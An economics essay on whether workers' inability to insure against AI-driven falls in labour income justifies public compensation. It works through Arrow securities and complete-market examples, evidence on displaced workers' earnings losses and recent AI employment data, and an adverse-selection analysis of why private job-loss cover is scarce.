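# Uninsurable Labour-Income Risk from AI: Do Missing Insurance Markets Justify Public Support for Displaced Workers?

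## Labour-income risk, insurance and missing markets

Labour-income risk is the chance that what a person can earn by working falls, through job loss or lower pay. Households can insure a house against fire and a life against early death, but almost nobody can buy a policy that pays out if their occupation stops being worth what it used to be. Governments fill part of the gap. Unemployment insurance makes temporary payments to people who have lost a job and are looking for another. Wage insurance, which is much rarer, makes up part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. (A displaced worker is someone who loses a job because employers no longer want the work from them, and not through their own fault or choice.)

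Artificial intelligence makes labour-income risk more serious because it could permanently reduce demand for many kinds of work at once. If workers cannot buy insurance against that, the missing market may give governments a reason to provide it themselves, or to redistribute money from the people who gain from AI to those who lose. The argument for this starts from a theory of markets for risk that economists developed in the early 1950s, and it uses a few ordinary words in narrow senses.

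### States and complete markets

Economists describe an uncertain future as a list of states, each of which is one way the future may turn out, such as "AI replaces this occupation". In *The Role of Securities in the Optimal Allocation of Risk-bearing*, Arrow (1964) imagined one security for each state, which pays one unit of money if that state occurs and nothing otherwise. Every real financial contract is a bundle of these securities. A bond that never defaults contains one of each, because it pays the same in every state, while a fire insurance policy contains only the securities for the states in which the house burns.

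If people can trade a security for every state at competitive prices, they can move income from any state where they expect to have plenty to any state where they expect to be short. Arrow proved that such trade, followed by ordinary buying and selling of goods, can reach any optimal allocation of risk, meaning one that no other arrangement could improve on for everybody. His system also needs fewer markets than separate contracts for each good in each state. With 10 possible states and 1,000 goods, it needs 1,010 markets instead of 10,000.

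Complete markets are an ideal in which people can buy, in advance, a payment for every possible state of the world. Actual markets are incomplete, because some of those payments are not for sale at any price. Violante's textbook chapter *Consumption* lists perfect enforcement of contracts and perfect information among the requirements for complete markets. Magill and Quinzii (2023), in the introduction to *Incomplete Markets*, add that people must correctly foresee the price of every good in every state, which they can hope to do only in a fairly stable economy. A technology that changes the value of whole occupations makes such foresight unlikely.

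Economists use complete markets as a benchmark, not as a description of the world. They compare what people actually get with what people would have agreed to if they had been able to trade every risk. Most models of incomplete markets, as Magill and Quinzii concede, assume that certain contracts are missing without explaining why. A model that included the reason might reach a different conclusion about what to do, and this caveat applies to everything that follows.

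### One worker's risk

Suppose a worker earns 100 and faces a 10% chance that this income will fall to 40. For simplicity, the worker has no savings and spends all income.

How much this risk harms a person depends on how fast the value of extra money falls as they get more of it. Economists measure this with relative risk aversion, which is how much a person dislikes proportional swings in consumption. When relative risk aversion is 2, the utility of consuming an amount *c* (a score for how much that consumption is worth to the person) is −1/*c*. The score can be negative because only comparisons between scores matter. An extra unit of consumption is then worth 1/*c*², so it is worth a little over six times as much to someone living on 40 as to someone living on 100.

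Weight each outcome by its probability and the worker's expected utility is

0.9 × (−1/100) + 0.1 × (−1/40) = −0.0115.

Guaranteed consumption of 1/0.0115, or about 87, gives the same score, so the worker would pay up to about 13 out of the 100 to eliminate the risk.

Full cover costs much less than 13 to provide. It pays 60 in one case out of ten, so the fair premium, which just covers expected claims, is 6. A worker who pays this consumes 94 whatever happens. Any price between 6 and 13 leaves the worker better off, and the 7 units between them can cover the insurer's staff, offices and profit. If no company sells the policy, the worker misses a gain worth up to 7% of the wage.

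That figure depends on the assumed risk aversion. *Relative Risk Aversion* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2025) collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies and corrected them for journals' tendency to publish large values. The corrected mean was 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. The paper also found that modellers systematically assume higher values than researchers estimate. At a risk aversion of 1, the same worker would pay at most about 9, which leaves an insurer less than 3 after expected claims. At 4, the worker would pay nearly 26. Readers should therefore check this assumption first when they see a confident estimate of the benefit of insuring workers.

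An insurer can charge close to 6 only because it pools the risks of many workers. Suppose 1,000 workers face this risk independently. About 100 of them will lose, and premiums of 6,000 will meet claims of about 6,000. The number of losers will typically differ from 100 by nine or ten, which is enough to worry a small company. Among a million workers, the typical difference is 300 on an expected 100,000, or 0.3%. Risk that falls on some people and not others in this way is called individual risk (economists say idiosyncratic), and sharing it across a large pool leaves hardly any of it.

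Two well-known problems can still undermine private insurance. Adverse selection means that people who know they are at high risk tend to be the ones who buy, which raises the premium and drives safer customers away. In *Social Insurance*, Chetty and Finkelstein (2012) review why governments intervene in insurance markets and focus mainly on selection. Moral hazard means that insured people tend to do less to avoid or shorten the loss, for instance by searching less hard for a new job.

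A worker without an insurance policy can still try consumption smoothing, which means keeping spending steady as income changes, by saving and borrowing. How well this works depends on how long the loss lasts. Krueger (2025), in *Macroeconomics with Household Heterogeneity*, gives the standard theoretical result that a household that can only save and borrow covers nearly all of a temporary fall in income but none of a permanent one. A month without pay reduces savings slightly, but a wage that stays at 40 for twenty years will exhaust any ordinary savings account, and no bank will lend against earnings that will not return.

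Real households are somewhat better insured against income shocks than the theory predicts. Kaplan and Violante (2010) report an earlier estimate for the United States that 95% of a temporary shock to income after taxes and transfers, and 36% of a permanent one, does not affect consumption. Households therefore still cut their spending by nearly two thirds of any permanent loss that remains after taxes and benefits have cushioned it.

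### When every worker loses at once

Now change one thing. Instead of one worker in ten falling to 40, there is a 10% chance that all of them do, together.

Each worker's own odds are exactly as before, but the pool can no longer cover its claims. A thousand workers pay in 6,000, and in the bad state they all claim, for a total of 60,000. Adding more workers in the same position increases claims as fast as premiums. This is aggregate risk, which strikes many people at once, so pooling it among them does not remove it. *Individual Risk and Mutual Insurance* (1996) uses mutual insurance for individual risk and Arrow's securities for aggregate risk. Those securities need a seller who does not also lose in the bad state.

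AI owners gain in the state in which workers lose, so they could insure workers against that loss. Suppose there are as many owners as workers, with the same risk aversion of 2, and an owner's income is 100 in the ordinary state and 220 in the AI state. An extra unit of consumption is then worth the same to both in the ordinary state, but in the AI state it is worth about thirty times as much to a worker on 40 as to an owner on 220. Owners value extra money less in the AI state than in the ordinary state, so they can promise workers money in the AI state in return for a smaller sum in the ordinary state.

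With complete markets, workers and owners trade until no further trade would benefit both. The value of an extra unit of consumption to a worker, relative to its value to an owner, is then the same in both states. Violante shows that if everyone has the same constant relative risk aversion, each person therefore consumes the same share of total output in both states.

1. Add up output for one worker and one owner. It is 200 in the ordinary state and 100 more than that less the worker's 60 plus a further 20, that is 40 + 220 = 260, in the AI state.
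2. Find the price of a unit in the AI state, measured in units of the ordinary state. It is the odds multiplied by a correction for plenty: (0.1/0.9) × (200/260)² = 0.0657. The correction is there because a unit is worth less when there is more to go round.
3. Value both incomes at that price. The worker's is worth 100 + 0.0657 × 40 = 102.6. The two incomes together are worth 200 + 0.0657 × 260 = 217.1. The worker's share is 102.6/217.1, or 47.3%.

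The worker therefore consumes 47.3% of the total in both states, which is about 94.5 of 200 in the ordinary state and about 123 of 260 in the AI state. The owner consumes the rest.

| | Ordinary state | AI state | Expected utility | Certain consumption of equal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker, no trade | 100 | 40 | −0.01150 | 87.0 |
| Worker, complete markets | 94.5 | 122.9 | −0.01033 | 96.8 |
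| Owner, no trade | 100 | 220 | −0.00945 | 105.8 |
| Owner, complete markets | 105.5 | 137.1 | −0.00926 | 107.9 |

Both sides gain from the trade. The worker gives up 5.5 in the ordinary state and receives 83 in the AI state. At odds of nine to one against the AI state, the fair price for 83 would be 9.2. Because the cover costs much less than that, the worker buys enough of it to be better off in the AI state than in the ordinary one. The owners accept less than the fair price because their income is much higher in the AI state and they want to even it out.

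Korinek (2019), in *Labor in the Age of Automation and Artificial Intelligence*, divides the effect of a new technology into extra output and a zero-sum redistribution through prices and wages. If an AI system reads medical scans, for example, the extra output is better diagnoses for patients. The redistribution is a fall in radiologists' wages and a rise in the wages of nurses and of the specialists who rely on radiologists. In the worker-and-owner example, owners gain 120 in the AI state, of which 60 is what the workers lost and 60 is new. Without the new 60, owners would rise only to 160, and complete markets would give the worker 94 in both states, the same as the worker got in the first stage by buying ordinary insurance at the fair price. With the new 60 included, anything the worker receives above 94 in the AI state therefore comes from the extra output.

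The example's assumptions favour the trade. Both sides agree that the probability is 10%, the owners pay what they promised, and they build the same AI even though they have signed away 83 of the 120 it would have brought them. QuantEcon's *Competitive Equilibria with Arrow Securities* has Python code for the same kind of economy, which readers can use to try other incomes and probabilities.

Actual economies are far from the fixed-share rule. The usual test, which Violante sets out, is whether a household's consumption follows total consumption, as it would with complete markets, or the household's own income, as it would with no insurance. In the studies he surveys, the result is somewhere in between. Cochrane (1991) found that American households' spending on food responded to some of the setbacks he examined, including involuntary job loss and long illness. Attanasio and Davis (1996)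 compared groups of Americans, defined by education and year of birth, as their earnings diverged in the 1980s. They called the result a "spectacular failure" of full insurance. Their study is more relevant to AI, because a technology that devalues a skill harms everyone who has it, and those people cannot insure one another.

### Insurance and redistribution

Under complete markets, each owner pays each worker 83 in the AI state. A government could produce the same payment with a tax. The difference is that people agree to insurance before they know who will lose, whereas redistribution moves money after they know.

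The timing of the transfer matters to the owners. Under the contract, they stood to collect 5.5 in the ordinary state, and they judged the bargain worth having. If there was no contract and a government takes 83 from each owner once the AI state has arrived, each goes from 220 to 137 and has received nothing in return. The tax may still be a good idea, but the owners' consent can no longer justify it.

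Public finance also distinguishes social insurance from redistribution by what triggers the payment. In a lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare, the teacher explains that social insurance pays out after an event, such as retirement or disability, while redistribution responds to low income. By that test, a benefit for displaced workers is insurance even if Parliament passes it the day after they lose their jobs. The test is useful for classifying programmes, but it does not help determine whether people would have bought compensation for AI, which depends on the date.

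Whether support for displaced workers counts as redistribution or as correcting a market failure matters because economists justify the two differently. Finkelstein and Hendren (2025), in *14.472 Public Finance II*, a graduate course at MIT, name these as the main reasons for a government to intervene. The case for redistribution depends on a view about fairness, on which people differ, while the case for correcting a market failure needs only the premise that people should be able to get what they would willingly have paid for.

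### The claim to be tested

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, use the benchmark to treat compensation as a response to market failure rather than as redistribution. They imagine perfect insurance that people buy behind a "veil of ignorance", before they know whether they will be workers or innovators. Everyone would insure against being a worker whose wages an innovation lowers. The winners from an innovation would then pay the losers under the insurance contract, so everyone would gain from technological progress and vote for it.

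Workers cannot buy insurance against losing labour income to AI. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that compensating displaced workers brings the economy closer to the outcome of a well-functioning market in risk, and so makes it more efficient when judged before the displacement occurs. They criticise politicians who oppose compensation in the name of the free market, because an ideal free market would have provided it. In their conference slides, *Artificial Intelligence, Worker-Replacing Technological Change and Income Distribution* (2017), they describe the role of redistribution as "to emulate missing markets rather than interfering with markets". Korinek (2021) repeats the argument as one of two reasons why at least some redistribution should be possible on efficiency grounds.

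Under their contract, people insure before they know whether they will be workers or owners, whereas the workers in the worked example already know. Suppose that each person has an even chance of becoming either. If all of them insure before finding out, everyone consumes 100 in the ordinary state and 130 in the AI state. That is worth as much as a certain 102, more than the 100 they would have had in a world without AI. A worker who insures after finding out ends up with the equivalent of 97. Complete markets remove most of that worker's risk, but the possibility of AI still does harm. As Korinek and Stiglitz point out, once AI has a real chance of arriving, workers must pay a premium to shed the risk, and the premium is itself a loss. Insurance removes the need for redistribution only if people buy it before they know their roles, so a market for AI cover that opened tomorrow would not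 be enough.

The claim also depends on how one treats pecuniary externalities, which are the harms or benefits that one person's choice causes others through prices or wages. Firms that adopt AI lower the wages of people who never dealt with them. When markets are complete, economists do not count this as inefficient, since one side's loss is another's gain and everyone is insured. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that it does cause inefficiency when risk markets are imperfect. In a 2019 brief, Korinek takes the more conventional view that such effects matter to people who care about equity as well as efficiency, but can be ignored by those who care only about efficiency. The two positions are consistent only if the brief is about well-insured people, and displaced workers are not well insured.

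Korinek and Stiglitz set one limit themselves. If moving money from innovators to workers destroys enough output on the way, there may be no transfer that leaves the workers as well off as before, and it would be rational for them to oppose the innovation. The step from "people would have bought this" to "a government should pay it" therefore needs more than the benchmark can supply. It depends on the answers to these questions:

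- How much do displaced workers lose, for how long, and how much of it can they absorb out of savings, credit or another wage in the household?
- Why does no company sell the cover, and would the same obstacle stop a government?
- Can workers protect themselves by owning assets that rise in value when AI lowers their pay?
- Given what a government cannot observe or control, can it still improve on the market?
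- At what level does a more generous benefit start to cost more, in jobs that people are slower to find, than it gives in security?
- Which workers should the programme cover, and should it pay for lost jobs, lower wages or both?
- If displacement harms people who could not insure against it, is that also a reason to slow automation down?
- When wages never recover, does a contract that nobody signed give workers a claim on the owners of AI?

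## Measuring what displaced workers lose and what they can absorb themselves

Most job losses are not worth insuring for long. Davis and von Wachter (2011) point out in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* that American employers laid off about 7% of their workers every quarter between 1990 and 2011, and that many of those workers, perhaps most, lost little money. The case for insurance concerns people who permanently lose a job after years with one employer.

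### Earnings after a mass layoff

The classic estimate, from *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993), is that long-serving workers who left struggling firms lost an average of 25% of their annual earnings in the long term.

The 1992 working paper "Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers" uses Pennsylvania's quarterly earnings records for 1974 to 1986. It follows 9,568 people who left their employers between 1980 and 1986 and 14,028 who stayed. All had been with their firm since at least 1974. To separate layoffs from resignations and dismissals, the paper focuses on leavers whose firm had shrunk by more than 30% from its late-1970s peak. It then uses the stayers' earnings to estimate what each of these workers would have earned without the layoff.

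Workers' earnings began to fall about three years before their jobs ended. In the final quarter, they were already earning about $1,000 less than expected. Six years after the job ended, they were still earning $1,500 a quarter less than expected, with little sign of recovery after the third year. People who left healthier firms caught up within three to five years.

Displaced manufacturing workers in Pennsylvania who found a new job in their old industry were earning 20% less than expected six years later, while those who had to leave manufacturing were earning 38% less. If AI removed the demand for an occupation, more people would fall into the second group. Workers who kept their jobs at shrinking firms also fell behind, so the estimated loss was about 20% smaller when Jacobson and colleagues used them as the comparison group.

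Pennsylvania in the early 1980s was an unusually bad place to lose a job, but Jacobson and colleagues estimated that a labour market as strong as Philadelphia's would have reduced the long-term earnings loss by only 30%. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers Revisited*, Couch and Placzek (2010) repeated the analysis for Connecticut and found smaller losses. They attributed the difference to Pennsylvania's unusually high share of workers who had claimed unemployment insurance, since claimants bore most of the losses in both states.

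Davis and von Wachter used Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to extend the method to the whole country. They studied men aged 50 or younger who had worked for at least three years at a firm with 50 or more employees, and who lost the job when the firm cut at least 30% of its workforce. They compared these men with similar men who stayed with their employers in that year and the next two.

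| Workers | Loss at first | Loss later |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania, 1980s | over 50% | 25% after six years |
| Connecticut | over 30% | up to 15% after six years |
| US men, job lost in an expansion | 25% | about 10% after 10 to 20 years |
| US men, job lost in a recession | 39% | 15–20% after 10 to 20 years |

Davis and von Wachter added up losses over 20 years, discounting them at 5% a year. The average man lost the equivalent of 1.7 years of his old pay. The loss was about 1.1 years' pay for men who lost their jobs when unemployment was below 5%, and 2.8 years' pay when it was 8% or more. Women lost 1.5 years' pay on average. Men in their twenties lost more than the average man, at 2.1 years' pay, or 4.0 if they lost their jobs in a recession.

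Firms may lay off their weaker workers first, who would have earned less anyway, so the studies control for each worker's earlier earnings. This accounts for fixed differences between people. Von Wachter and two co-authors also compared all workers at firms with mass layoffs, including those who kept their jobs, with all workers at other firms, and got very similar results. The choice of comparison group matters more. Including people who quit or who lost jobs at firms without mass layoffs lowers the estimates by about a quarter, which still leaves a loss of more than a year's pay.

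Some of the harm from losing a job doesn't show up in earnings records. Davis and von Wachter cite research on mature men who lost stable jobs in Pennsylvania in the early 1980s. Their death rates rose by up to 100% in the short term and remained higher for 20 years. If the effect lasts, it would shorten their lives by a year or more. Insurance payments might reduce this harm but are unlikely to undo it.

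### Lost weeks and lost pay

A layoff costs a worker money through missed wages while out of work and lower pay in the next job. The loss from lower pay is usually much larger, although public debate is mostly about the missed wages.

Take a worker who earns 100 a year and expects to do so for another 20 years. The worker loses the job, spends six months unemployed, and then takes a job that pays 10% less and never catches up.

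1. Six months without work costs 50.
2. In the second half of the first year, the lower wage costs 5.
3. In each of the next 19 years it costs 10. Discounted at 5% a year, those losses are worth 121 today.
4. The lasting loss in pay is therefore 126, two and a half times the loss during unemployment.

The total is 176, or 1.76 years' pay, which is close to the national average of 1.7. Larger pay cuts make the imbalance greater:

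| New wage | Lost while out of work | Lost through lower pay | Total, in years of old pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% lower | 50 | 126 | 1.8 |
| 15% lower | 50 | 189 | 2.4 |
| 25% lower | 50 | 315 | 3.6 |

Even with the smallest pay cut, the worker would have to be unemployed for more than 14 months before the lost weeks cost more than the lower wage. Real earnings paths are less regular, since some people recover slowly and others lose job after job, but Davis and von Wachter also conclude that most of the loss comes from lower wages or shorter hours, because most people who lose a job return to work. Huckfeldt, in *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions*, notes that hours recover quickly, which leaves lower pay as the main problem.

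Unemployment insurance covers only the smaller loss. If it pays half the old wage for the six months, the worker in the first row receives 25 towards a loss of 176, or 14%. Even Germany's more generous system replaced only a modest share of displaced workers' lost earnings.

### What a household can absorb

Suppose the same worker has saved 50. Even without a benefit, that is enough to maintain the worker's old level of spending through six months of unemployment. To maintain it for the next 20 years as well, the worker would need savings of 176 on the day of the layoff if the money earned 5% a year after inflation, or 245 if it earned no return. Very few people have two years' pay set aside for this, and anyone who did would have had to live on much less while saving it.

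Borrowing has the same weakness. The borrower has to repay out of the lower wage, so a loan only postpones the fall in spending.

A partner's earnings help more. If two people earn 100 each and one takes a lasting 10% pay cut, household income falls by 5%. During the six months of unemployment, the couple still has half its income, whereas a single person has none. The partner may also work extra shifts for a few months, but would have to earn 10% more for the next 20 years to replace the lost wages. None of this helps much if AI lowers both partners' pay.

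An estimate from Blundell, Pistaferri and Preston (2008), reported by Kaplan and Violante, implies that even with such cushions, a household whose income after taxes and benefits falls permanently by 10% would cut its spending by about 6.4%.

This estimate averages over all kinds of households, including ones with plenty of savings. It may also overstate how well households are insured. Someone who expects a pay cut and starts spending less beforehand will change their spending less when it arrives, so their foresight can show up in the estimate as insurance.

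### Who bears the risk

Some workers are much more likely to lose their jobs than others. *A macroeconomic analysis of heterogeneous labor market risk* (Poschke and Yang, 2025) uses survey data on 2,447 American men followed since 1979. About a tenth of the men firmly attached to work had careers that the paper classes as unstable. Their jobs lasted less than a year on average, and they spent 31% of their time out of work, compared with 5% for the rest. They made up almost half of those without jobs at any given time.

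They also have little wealth, on average less than half that of low-paid men with stable careers. In Poschke and Yang's economic model, these men save hard while they have work, but repeated job loss uses up their savings. The cost of unstable employment in the model equals more than a third of their consumption, compared with 7.7% for low-paid stable workers and 3.5% for high-paid ones.

Three quarters of that cost is the income they do not earn. The remaining quarter comes from swings in their spending and from precautionary saving. This split matters for the argument about missing markets because fair insurance could remove the swings but would not make up for low average earnings. These men would claim so often that a fair premium would be very high. Making up for low average earnings is redistribution, unless people could have bought the cover before anyone knew who would have an unstable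 career.

AI may spread the risk differently. Earlier research on the same survey found that once a man's health and early work history are known, his industry and occupation add very little to a prediction of whether his career will be unstable. If AI devalues whole occupations, occupation will matter a lot, and some of the losers will be people who have never had reason to save for job loss.

### What AI has done to jobs so far

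Headlines often quote figures for exposure to AI, which measure how many of an occupation's tasks a system could do or speed up. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) cites an estimate that GPT-4, with likely additional software, could speed up more than half the tasks of over 46% of workers. This does not mean that 46% of workers will lose their jobs, because working faster may make a worker redundant or may lower the cost of each task enough that customers buy far more of the work.

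The largest payroll study, the August 2026 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), illustrates the difference. It uses ADP payroll records on 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month at a fixed set of firms, and divides occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4%, compared with 6% overall. The study found no sign of widespread job loss.

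They did find a large employment gap among young workers. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as it did in the less exposed ones (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers. The gap arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more, and base pay hardly changed.

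Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not call this a causal estimate. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap shrinks when they control for the education that each occupation requires. It is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. But the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, it remains when technology firms are excluded, and it is concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them. AI probably explains part of the gap, but nobody yet knows how much.

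*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) compares Danish firms instead of occupations. It matches an official survey of technology use to monthly records of every wage payment in Denmark. It projects each firm's employment from its 2021–2022 trend, then compares firms that first used AI in 2023 with firms that did not use it. By late 2025, employment at the adopters had fallen about 11% further below its projected level than employment at the other firms, but wages had not changed. The shortfall came entirely from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, and again from reduced hiring. It was 25% in the occupations most exposed to AI and 7% in other occupations.

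This estimate is not causal either, because a firm that adopts AI may already have planned to stay small. The firm-level effect is also small at the national level. Exposed industries in Denmark lost jobs, but Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of that pattern to adoption. The rest arose because those industries contained more shrinking firms of every kind. Several American studies from 2025, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite to support their own overall figures, also found no broad fall in exposed jobs.

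Workers' own accounts are consistent with a small effect so far. In a YouGov poll of 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026, about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9% said they had gained a promotion or other advancement because of it, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). However, workers may not know why they were let go, and the job-loss figure does not capture graduates who were never hired.

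Those missing hires may be numerous. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and the group RAISE US that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its 2005–2019 trend implied. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. The size of the shortfall also depends on the assumption that the 2005–2019 trend would have continued.

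Call centres are where one would expect to see displacement first. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) reports that worldwide headcount is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, after eight consecutive quarters of year-on-year decline. Before ChatGPT's release, call-centre employment in middle-income countries moved with other office work; since then it has stalled or fallen while other white-collar work has grown. The timing suggests that AI is a cause but does not prove it, since companies were also cutting costs in other ways.

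Revelio Labs also tracked where people go, which most studies of AI do not. In the middle-income countries it examined, only 10.8% of those who moved to other work took jobs in technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay rises by 7% to 13%. Half took other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. This is the kind of pay loss that lasts in the worked example, although Revelio's figures do not show how long it lasts in practice. The decline is not universal, since the wider outsourcing industry in the Philippines, which employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, is still growing, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026).

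Official statistics show a weak American labour market, but not mass unemployment. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, while economists had expected them to add 86,000 (Xinhua, *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November*, 2026). The Labor Department also lowered its earlier figures for September and October by 78,000 jobs (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). But unemployment fell to 4%, or 6.9 million people, and average hourly pay rose 3% over the year (Money Tracker Daily, *Jobs Report*, 2026).

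These totals cannot show how much of any change is due to AI. Low immigration, for example, means the economy needs fewer new jobs to keep unemployment steady. The unemployment rate also leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, and the labour force shrank by 178,000 in November.

A count of layoffs would miss even more. Suppose a firm employs 1,000 people in an occupation and 10% of them leave voluntarily each year. If it stops replacing them, it will employ 810 after two years, a fall of 19% without any layoffs. The people who would have had those 190 jobs may be unemployed or working for less elsewhere, but they do not appear in any record of displacement. They also have no old wage on which to base a benefit, so a programme that covers only displaced workers would pay them nothing.

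### Three forecasts

Sorting forecasts by what they predict for wages is more useful for designing insurance than Tawil's sorting of forecasters into the alarmed, the patient and the excited. The two groupings differ because forecasters in the same Tawil group can disagree about wages.

In the small-effect scenario, AI displaces some workers, but slowly enough for the economy to absorb them. Some who expect this argue that AI systems are unreliable and struggle with long and complex tasks, and that firms take years to reorganise around a new technology. Others expect higher productivity to create more jobs than it removes. The argument about weak capabilities goes out of date quickly because newer models keep improving on the tests it relies on. The argument about slow reorganisation is stronger. The share of Danish firms that use AI rose from 15% in 2023 to 43% in 2025, but about half of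 the adopters said it had not yet been profitable.

In a **hard transition**, demand for labour eventually recovers, but many people first lose their occupations and never regain their old pay. Handloom weavers are the usual precedent. Mechanised looms sharply reduced their wages and numbers in the early nineteenth century. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has said AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. If that happened faster than new work appeared, unemployment would rise. The American record suggests that each displaced worker would then lose closer to 2.8 years' pay than the 1.1 years' pay typical when unemployment is below 5%, as it is now. An insurer that based its premiums on today's losses would underestimate both the number of claims and their size.

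In a lasting collapse in labour demand, AI does most work more cheaply than people can, including new jobs of the kind that earlier technologies created for people. Korinek has raised the possibility that "labor itself becomes optional for the economy". Displaced workers would have no better job to wait or retrain for, and payments meant to bridge a gap between jobs would have no end date.

The evidence so far does not settle which forecast is right. Overall employment has held up, as expected under the first, but the other two could also begin this way, with firms hiring fewer beginners. The clearest warning would be if employment in exposed occupations also fell behind for experienced workers, who have the most pay to lose. That had not happened by June 2026.

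## Finding out why no company sells the cover

No insurer sells a policy against a lasting fall in what an occupation pays. Either companies cannot supply one at a price workers would accept, or workers do not want one. The case for public insurance depends on the first explanation, because a government would not help workers by making them pay for cover they do not want.

### What workers can buy

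Some companies do sell short-term cover for job loss. In Britain, a 25-year-old can insure £2,000 a month for premiums starting at £40.20 a month, and the policy pays for up to six or twelve months (Simons, *Best Insurance revives standalone unemployment insurance*, 2025). Only a few firms sell redundancy cover on its own, and most policies pay for a year at most (Which?, *Best income protection insurance in the UK 2026*, 2026). Indian insurers offer job-loss cover as an add-on to other policies, according to a November 2026 article in the Hindi newspaper Patrika.

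These policies cover weeks without work but not lower wages afterwards. The worker in the earlier example, who spent six months unemployed and then took a 10% pay cut, lost 176 in total, of which 126 came from lower pay. A policy that replaced the full wage for those six months would still leave more than 70% of the loss uncovered.

The cover is also expensive. The 25-year-old pays £482 a year. On the plausible assumptions that 3% of customers claim each year and draw three months of benefit on average, claims would cost £180 per customer and the premium would be 2.7 times the fair price. Which? collected quotes of about £13 to £22 a month for a policy that pays a 30-year-old office worker £1,500 a month, until age 65 if necessary, when illness or injury prevents work. So insurers will cover a loss of income that lasts for decades, but these policies exclude redundancy. Illness mostly strikes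 people one at a time, and a doctor can confirm it.

At least two start-ups have designed cover for job loss linked to AI. Singularity (2025) announced a policy that pays up to half of take-home pay for three, six or twelve months. It pays only if the employer lays the customer off and Singularity's own index of AI displacement for that occupation has passed an agreed level. The announcement says established insurers underwrite the policies but names none, and Artemis' *Artificial intelligence taken your job?* reports that the company "will partner" with insurers. BetaList's *eve* page describes the other product, which offers software engineers monthly payments after a layoff linked to AI, and gives indicative prices ahead of launch.

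Few people seem to be looking for such cover. Insurance Post's *Demand for unemployment cover doubles* reports that enquiries to Best Insurance more than doubled from 1,413 in the first quarter of 2025 to 2,903 in the last, but that is still a tiny number in a country with tens of millions of workers. The economist Robin Hanson, on the blog Overcoming Bias, has long urged people who worry about AI to set up insurance against machines taking most jobs, but has yet to persuade any of them to pursue it. Still, low sales at nearly three times the fair price would not prove that workers would refuse to buy cover at the fair price.

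### How adverse selection empties a market

Suppose each worker earns 100, which could fall to 40. Half the workers are in a safe group, where the chance of this is 2%, and half are in a risky group, where it is 20%. Each worker knows their own group, but the insurer does not. As before, relative risk aversion is 2.

1. Full cover pays 60, so the fair premium is 1.2 for a safe worker and 12 for a risky one.
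2. The insurer has to charge everyone the same. If everyone buys, it breaks even at 6.6.
3. A safe worker's expected utility without cover equals that of a certain 97.1, so full cover is worth at most 2.9 to them. They don't buy.
4. Only risky workers remain, and the premium rises to 12. They still buy, because the cover is worth 23 to them.

Safe workers end up uninsured even though they would have paid more than twice their fair premium. If there are many risk groups instead of two, each price rise drives out the safest remaining customers, and this can continue until no one buys cover.

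A much smaller policy might just survive in this example. The first unit of cover is worth 0.113 to a safe worker, who needs it badly on an income of 40, and it costs 0.11 to supply to the whole pool. To test whether adverse selection destroys a market, we should therefore check whether anyone would pay, for the first unit of cover, the average cost of covering everyone at least as risky as they are.

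Hendren (2017), in *Knowledge of Future Job Loss and Implications for Unemployment Insurance*, applied this test to job loss using two long-running American surveys. One of them, the Health and Retirement Study, asked people in work for the percentage chance that they would lose their job in the next 12 months. Hendren compared 26,640 answers with what then happened. Among people with the same industry, occupation, pay, length of service, age, sex and region, those who gave a higher chance lost their jobs more often. Each extra ten percentage points in the answer went with 0.8 percentage points of extra risk, compared with an average risk of 3.1%. An insurer that collected all those facts, which is more than the companies in this market have collected, would still know less than its customers about their risk of losing a job.

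People also act on what they know. In the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, household heads who became unemployed had cut their food spending by 2.7% one to two years earlier, while they were still employed and their income had not fallen. In the other survey, the spouses of people who put their chance of losing a job above 50% were about two percentage points more likely to start work, against a usual rate of 3.9%. Workers who respond to a warning in these ways would presumably also buy insurance if anyone offered it.

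The fall in food spending also gives an estimate of how much workers want cover. People make that 2.7% cut in a year when they learn only about a tenth of the information about a coming job loss. Scaled up, the cut implies that someone who went from being sure of keeping a job to being sure of losing it would reduce spending by nearly 30%. With a relative risk aversion of 2, this means workers would pay a markup of about 60% over the fair price. The response of husbands and wives gives a similar figure. The usual method, which compares spending before and after unemployment, gives a markup of only about 20%.

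An insurer would need far more. Hendren calculated that the average markup needed to cover the riskier customers is at least 77%, or 72% if the insurer could also see medical histories. These are minimums because the survey answers reveal only part of what people know. Hendren then made further assumptions about the errors in those answers and estimated that the lowest markup at which an insurer could break even is 336%. Job loss is much further from being insurable than life or long-term care is for people whom insurers reject because they are already ill. Hendren's earlier estimates of the same kind for those people were 42% for life insurance and 83% for long-term care.

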